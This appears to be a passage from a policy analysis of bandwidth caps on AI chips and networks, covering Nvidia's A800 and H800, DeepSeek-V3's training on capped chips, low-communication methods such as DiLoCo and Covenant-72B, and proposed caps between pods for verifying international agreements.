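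Using Llama's batch size of 16.8 million tokens and 126 layers, instead of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, raises the closed-form limit by a factor of 11, to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Depth is even less certain than batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred how depth grows by looking at a single set of models, whose developers had not tested whether shallower, wider models would perform as well.

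Other assumptions make the limits too high. The model leaves out chip failures, and its assumption of one expert per token in each layer understates the traffic of models such as DeepSeek-V3. The limit also rises with training time, and would be four times as high for a six-month run as for a three-month run.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that the compute used in such runs was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Leading developers disclose little about their training, so a figure for 2026 has to be extrapolated from this trend. Two years of growth would bring the largest runs to around 10²⁷ FLOP, a twentieth of the baseline limit of 2 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI expected developers to reach that limit about three years from 2024, but its figures imply closer to four years, or 2028.

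The extrapolated size of the largest runs, 10²⁷ FLOP, is also close to the 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the formula gives for H100 nodes with half the bandwidth. On the baseline assumptions, a cap that halved the speed of the scale-out network would therefore start to affect the largest runs at about their present size. With larger batches or 72-chip racks, it would affect them only once runs are larger.

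### The A800 and H800

Nvidia slowed NVLink on its chips for China to comply with a real cap. *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes how Nvidia made the A800. Manufacturers build tiny fuses into chips so that they can switch off defective parts, and Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links. According to Allen, who directs an AI research centre at the think tank CSIS, US officials had expected a chip designed around the rule to take years. The H800 required some redesign, but not a new chip.

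HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* gives the A800's link speed as 400 GB/s, counting both directions, down from 600 GB/s on the A100. Press figures for the H800 differ, but Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek, who trained on the chip, report a cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. That is 200 GB/s per direction, the figure used above for Llama. The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific computing but hardly for training AI.

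Analysts judged the effect to be small. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Wafer Wars*, an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that chips with slightly reduced bandwidth kept "near identical performance in actual AI applications", and that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China. Citing reporting by The Information, Allen writes that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while customers in China could buy the A800 and H800 legally. By early 2024, after the US government had banned both, his industry sources described large-scale smuggling of H100s. This suggests that buyers did not think the faster links were worth smuggling for, though it does not measure how much training speed they lost.

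### How DeepSeek trained on capped chips

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is the most detailed published account of a large training run on H800s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips, with 16 pipeline stages and the experts spread over 64 chips in eight nodes. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and later training brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours.

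The developers used no tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. The cap may not have been the only reason, since Nvidia's engineers also trained the same model without tensor parallelism on GB200 racks, which have much faster NVLink. The H800 nodes had a 50 GB/s InfiniBand link for each chip, the same as H100 nodes.

Without tensor parallelism, the heaviest traffic was the exchange between experts. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, and if these were on eight different nodes, a chip would send the token over InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts on at most four nodes. A chip sends the token once to each of these nodes, and the receiving chip passes it over NVLink to the chips that hold the chosen experts. This at least halves the InfiniBand traffic compared with the worst case. DeepSeek also sent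 tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which took half the bandwidth of 16-bit numbers.

Even so, communication took about as long as computation. DeepSeek therefore fed microbatches into the pipeline from both ends, so that a chip could compute on one while exchanging data for another. This overlaps nearly all expert traffic with computation, but each chip has to store two copies of its share of the parameters. The method also uses up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor units to manage communication, leaving about 15% fewer for arithmetic.

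Not all of this effort was due to the cap. In the time InfiniBand takes to deliver a token to a node, NVLink can pass it on to 3.2 experts, even at the H800's reduced speed. With eight experts on four nodes, NVLink has to pass each token to only two experts per node on average. InfiniBand was therefore the slower part of the exchange, and full-speed NVLink would not have removed that bottleneck. An H100 cluster with the same layout would also have needed processor units to manage InfiniBand traffic.

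### What the DeepSeek run can test

The cost of the cap remains uncertain because nobody has published a run identical to DeepSeek's on uncapped chips. In the closest comparison, Nvidia's engineers reached 368 trillion FLOP per second per chip with the same model on 1,024 H100s. DeepSeek's H800s averaged between 343 and 386 trillion over pre-training, depending on whether the count includes the arithmetic that compares tokens with one another. The two teams used different software and numbers of chips, so a modest loss from the slower NVLink could easily go unnoticed. If the cap had halved the chip's speed, DeepSeek's software would have had to be about twice as efficient as Nvidia's to produce these figures.

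There is also some doubt about which chips DeepSeek used. Allen notes that the company would have had reason to conceal any use of H100s, which were illegal to export to China. But he finds its claim to have used H800s plausible because so many of its techniques suit chips with slow links, and he concludes that a developer could train a model like V3 on H800s alone.

DeepSeek's run does not test the limits that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated. With 37 billion parameters in use for each token, it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 6,000 times less than their baseline limit. The 2022 rule also slowed NVLink, which connects chips within a node, while B in their formula is the bandwidth between nodes. DeepSeek's success shows that developers can train a strong model with NVLink at less than half speed, but it is not evidence about a much larger run with a slower network between nodes.

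In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, attributes the A800 and H800 to "specification errors" in the 2022 rule. But he argues that total computing capacity matters most, and thinks single training runs are the wrong measure of such controls. Even American companies use only a fraction of their computing power to train their leading models, so a country with much less can still concentrate enough chips on one project. It will have fewer left for experiments, competing developers and serving users. Heim puts the US advantage at roughly ten to one, although the shares in his chart, 77% and 12%, imply closer to six to one.

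By this measure, the 2022 cap achieved little. If it slowed training by about a tenth, it had about the same effect as removing a tenth of the chips, while China could still buy as many A800s and H800s as Nvidia would sell. The size of DeepSeek's cluster also supports Heim's emphasis on the number of chips. Zhao and colleagues write that their scale-out network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, eight times as many as the V3 run used, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept them to just over two thousand.

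## Whether training can adapt, and how low a cap must go

DeepSeek adapted to slower NVLink by rearranging its traffic, but its chips still exchanged data at every training step. Developers can also weaken the effect of a cap on the scale-out network by letting groups of chips train separately for many steps, or avoid a cap by using chips it does not cover. Some researchers have therefore proposed caps of 1 MB/s or less between groups of chips, hundreds of thousands to millions of times lower than the US export thresholds.

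### How DiLoCo works

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, as an alternative to combining gradients after every step. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe one round of it:

1. Every group of chips starts from the same parameters and takes H training steps on its own share of the data.
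2. Each group subtracts its new parameters from those it started with.
3. The groups average these differences over the network.
4. Each group applies the average to the starting parameters, and the next round begins from the result.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two groups end the round with 0.90 and 0.96. The decreases are 0.10 and 0.04, an average of 0.07, so the simplest update would give 0.93. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds and improves the model considerably.

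The average contains one number per parameter, as a gradient does, so each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism. But exchanges happen only once every H steps, so average traffic falls by a factor of H. A copy of Llama 3 405B that exchanges 16-bit gradients every 6.2 seconds needs about 131 GB/s in each direction. With 100 local steps between exchanges, average traffic drops to 1.3 GB/s, and with 500 it drops to 0.26 GB/s.

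The peak bandwidth needed does not fall, because each exchange still involves the whole model at once. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep computing. Developers can also send the differences at lower precision. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that using 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised the model's error by 0.09%, while using 2 bits raised it by 32%.

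All of this reduces traffic between groups. Within a group, the chips still exchange tensor, pipeline or expert traffic at every step, so DiLoCo does not make up for the slower NVLink that resulted from the 600 GB/s rule of 2022.

### The cost in quality

DiLoCo is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, and the model can turn out worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares small language models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. With two nodes, raising the number of local steps from 128 to 512 cut total traffic from 94 to 23.6 GB but raised perplexity from 35.4 to 36.4. Ordinary training reached 34.1. But with four nodes, the model with 128 local steps did slightly better than ordinary training, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

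Quality also tends to fall as the number of groups grows. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If this trend continued to 10,000 groups, a developer would need about six times as much compute to train an equally good model.

The penalty was hardly visible in Google's 2026 experiments. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models with up to 9 billion parameters in eight groups. The largest model averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks and 55.3% on image benchmarks, against 67.8% and 56.2% with ordinary data parallelism. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that Acker and colleagues found in 2025 that their own variant of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

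### Training over slow links

Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of this work, reports that in a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model, the method reduced the bandwidth needed between eight data centers from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second (25 to 0.1 GB/s). The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (0.25 to 0.6 GB/s), more than 20 times faster than with ordinary data parallelism. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call that comparison somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

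*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, trained over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants trained it at a time, each with at least eight B200s, and they synchronised every 30 steps. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This was 146 times less data than sending all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each. Participants largely carried over what they left out to later updates.

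In each round, the chips computed for 20 minutes and communicated for 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5% of the time computing. Lidin and colleagues give the link speeds as at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which is too slow for 70 seconds of communication. An update is about 2 GB at this compression, so a participant would need 10 minutes to download 19 of them at 500 megabits per second. The numbers roughly agree if each of a participant's eight chips had its own 500 megabits per second. If each participant had only one such link, the chips would have computed for about two-thirds of the time.

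Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in an ordinary data center, scored 65.5%, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, below K2's 82.9% and LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. The three models had different training data, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of infrequent communication, but they rule out a collapse in quality. Consilience, an earlier 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, scored only 24.2% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing among four answers.

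Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a seventh as much as DeepSeek-V3. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised runs. Compute was growing about 20-fold a year for internet runs and 5-fold for centralised ones, so the gap would close in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts this will happen by 2030, mainly because it expects internet projects to have trouble gathering enough chips. It does not expect bandwidth to limit them soon.

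### Distant data centers with fast fibre

A large company can connect distant sites without DiLoCo if it is free to lay its own fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of cable. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than the 2 × 10²⁸ that Epoch AI gave as a limit in 2024, but its batch would also be far larger, at 1.1 billion tokens.

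The sites would compute for about 5 seconds per step and exchange gradients in less than a quarter of a second. The exchange would require 6 petabits per second, or 750,000 GB/s, between neighbouring sites, which is 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. But the smallest site would have about 110,000 chips, so each link would carry only about 7 GB/s per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen training by at most 5%.

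Distance itself is therefore not much of an obstacle. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get enough power, because these are simpler to build and run.

### Huawei's own network

A cap on exported chips does not apply to the chips and links that a country makes for itself. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has developed a link called Unified Bus, which joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips in its CloudMatrix 384 system. In the Epoch AI article *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) put Unified Bus's speed at less than half that of Nvidia's NVLink. They list 540 GB/s for the Ascend 910C and 1,800 GB/s for Nvidia's B200, counting both directions.

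But the Ascend chip also does arithmetic at only a third of the B200's speed, so it has less data to exchange. Relative to arithmetic speed, its link bandwidth is about 90% of the B200's. Huawei's system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in a B200 rack, which gives it about 1.8 times the rack's peak arithmetic speed. On these figures, Huawei's links would not hold back training much more than Nvidia's do.

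Blablová and Rahman identify manufacturing and software as Huawei's main bottlenecks. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of the older Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Developers describe Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented. Slower links on exported chips would give Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei, but in 2025 it could not have supplied enough chips to replace Nvidia's.

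### Caps between pods

The cap can be much lower if the aim is to prevent large training runs but still allow inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Unlike in training, each copy of the model can work without communicating with the others, so little more than text has to enter and leave its pod.

In January 2024, Kulp, Heim and colleagues at RAND proposed the "fixed set", a small group of chips with fast links to one another, which the manufacturer would build so that an operator could not easily connect it to other chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adapted the idea to chips already in use. Operators would install network equipment that limits the traffic between pods, and inspectors and security cameras would check that it stayed in place. A government could easily relax such a limit if circumstances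 changed, but could also easily abandon it.

As an example, Scher and Thiergart calculated the bandwidth needed by pods of 128 H100s, each holding one copy of Llama 3 405B. Training needs 131 GB/s in each direction. For inference, they estimate that a pod can read at most 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kB/s, about 1.5 million times less than training needs.

To allow for low-communication training, they then assumed that developers could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress each one 100-fold, which reduces the required bandwidth to 13 MB/s. They wanted to make large training runs about 100 times slower, so they suggested a cap of 125 kB/s (1 megabit per second), just above what inference needs.

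Pipeline parallelism would not get around this cap, although it sends much less data than exchanging gradients. If each pod held different layers, it would pass on thousands of numbers for every token. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a pipeline with a model width of 5,000 could process 12.5 tokens per second under the cap. With 100-fold compression it could process 1,250 per second, about 1/2,000 of the rate of Meta's Llama run.

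### The 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compared the traffic between two nodes, each with two A100s, during training and inference. They trained two small language models, one dense and one mixture-of-experts, and ran finished models. Training averaged 2 to 3 GB/s, and text inference about 10 kB/s. Image generation peaked at 700 kB/s. They proposed a cap of 1 MB/s, and all their inference tests stayed within it once the model had loaded.

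They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model using DiLoCo with 500 local steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. At 1 MB/s, 10 TB would take 116 days to send and 100 GB about 28 hours. The original run sent its 10 TB at about 2 GB/s, which takes less than an hour and a half. Even with DiLoCo, the capped run would last about 20 times as long as the original, a severe slowdown but well short of 100-fold.

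A larger model makes each exchange slower. The table shows how long a pod would need to send one update of a 405-billion-parameter model.

| Form of the update | Size | At 1 MB/s | At 125 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per number | 810 GB | 9.4 days | 75 days |
| 4 bits per number | 203 GB | 2.3 days | 19 days |
| Compressed as in Covenant-72B | 11 GB | 3.1 hours | 25 hours |

Computing 500 local steps of the Llama run would take 52 minutes. At 1 MB/s, sending the resulting update with 16 bits per number would take about 260 times as long, more than enough to meet Scher and Thiergart's aim. With Covenant-72B's compression, sending it would take less than four times as long as the computing.

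The last figure is optimistic for the developer because it leaves out the time to receive the other pods' updates and assumes more local steps than the 30 that Covenant-72B combined with this compression. With 30 steps, sending an update at 1 MB/s would take 60 times as long as computing it, and sending it at 125 kB/s would take nearly 500 times as long.

### What inference needs

A cap must not go below the traffic of legitimate inference, which rises as chips get faster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a current 72-chip node could handle up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At two bytes per token, the whole node's traffic would be 1.4 MB/s. Their cap of 1 MB/s suits the four chips they tested but would be a little too low for this node, and Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 kB/s would be far too low.

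Compression would help here too. Scher and Thiergart think text could probably be compressed to less than one bit per token, which would bring the node's traffic below 90 kB/s. Images and video are harder to compress further because their formats are usually compressed already, so a regulator might have to set separate limits for pods that generate them.

Loading a model is another exception. At 125 kB/s, Llama 3 405B would take 75 days to load. Scher and Thiergart suggest equipment that occasionally allows full speed, for instance once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading models through a server that the inspectors trust and that could check the files first.

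### Training that a cap would miss

Capping bandwidth between pods does not restrict training inside a pod. At the per-chip speed of Meta's run, 128 H100s would need about two years to perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. At the speed Nvidia's engineers reached on GB200 racks, the same number of chips would need about nine months. A regulator would therefore have to reduce the number of chips allowed per pod as chips improve, even though larger pods make inference more efficient.

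Some kinds of training also send little data between pods. In fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, developers train only a small set of additional weights. If these amounted to 0.1% of the size of a 405-billion-parameter model, a pod could send them at 1 MB/s in under 14 minutes.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, and developers then train it on the scored results. Most of the computing is inference, which generates the attempts. Epoch AI reports that in INTELLECT-2, a run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the nodes generating attempts used four times as much compute as those training the model. The generating pods, however, need updated weights from time to time. Sending the weights of a model this size at 16 bits per number would take about 18 hours at 1 MB/s, so a cap would still slow such a run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not settle by how much.

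The prototype was also far from a working system. It ran small models on four chips, so it could not reproduce the traffic of a production cluster, which combines several forms of parallelism. The measurements came from software on the operator's machines, so an inspector would have to trust the operator's reports. An operator could also try to evade the monitoring, and the prototype's security is largely untested.

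### Will better methods defeat the caps?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* objects more broadly that training that needs less communication can move outside large data centers, which are attractive to regulators because they are easy to detect and few organisations own them. For a cap between pods, the concern is that each improvement in compression or increase in local steps lets developers do more training under the same limit.

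Training has already adapted to some extent. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart assumed a 10,000-fold reduction in the data sent, but their evidence for compression came from fine-tuning, and the low-communication models they cited had at most a few billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since been pre-trained with both methods. Each participant sent about 2,200 times less data than it would have by sending 16-bit gradients at every step, which is within a factor of five of Scher and Thiergart's assumption.

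Scher and Thiergart reply that the gap between training and inference is so large that further improvements are unlikely to close it, though regulators may have to lower the caps over time. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 paper on a successor method, still describes DiLoCo's synchronisation as bandwidth-heavy. Using many small pods also takes more compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that 128 groups would need about 2.6 times as much as one to produce an equally good model.

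The reply is convincing for uncompressed updates, because even a 1 MB/s cap slows a large run more than 100-fold. It is weaker for updates compressed as heavily as Covenant-72B's. If that compression also works with hundreds of local steps, slowing a Llama-sized run 100-fold would require a cap well below 125 kB/s. A fast inference pod could then stay under the cap only by compressing its text heavily or using fewer chips.
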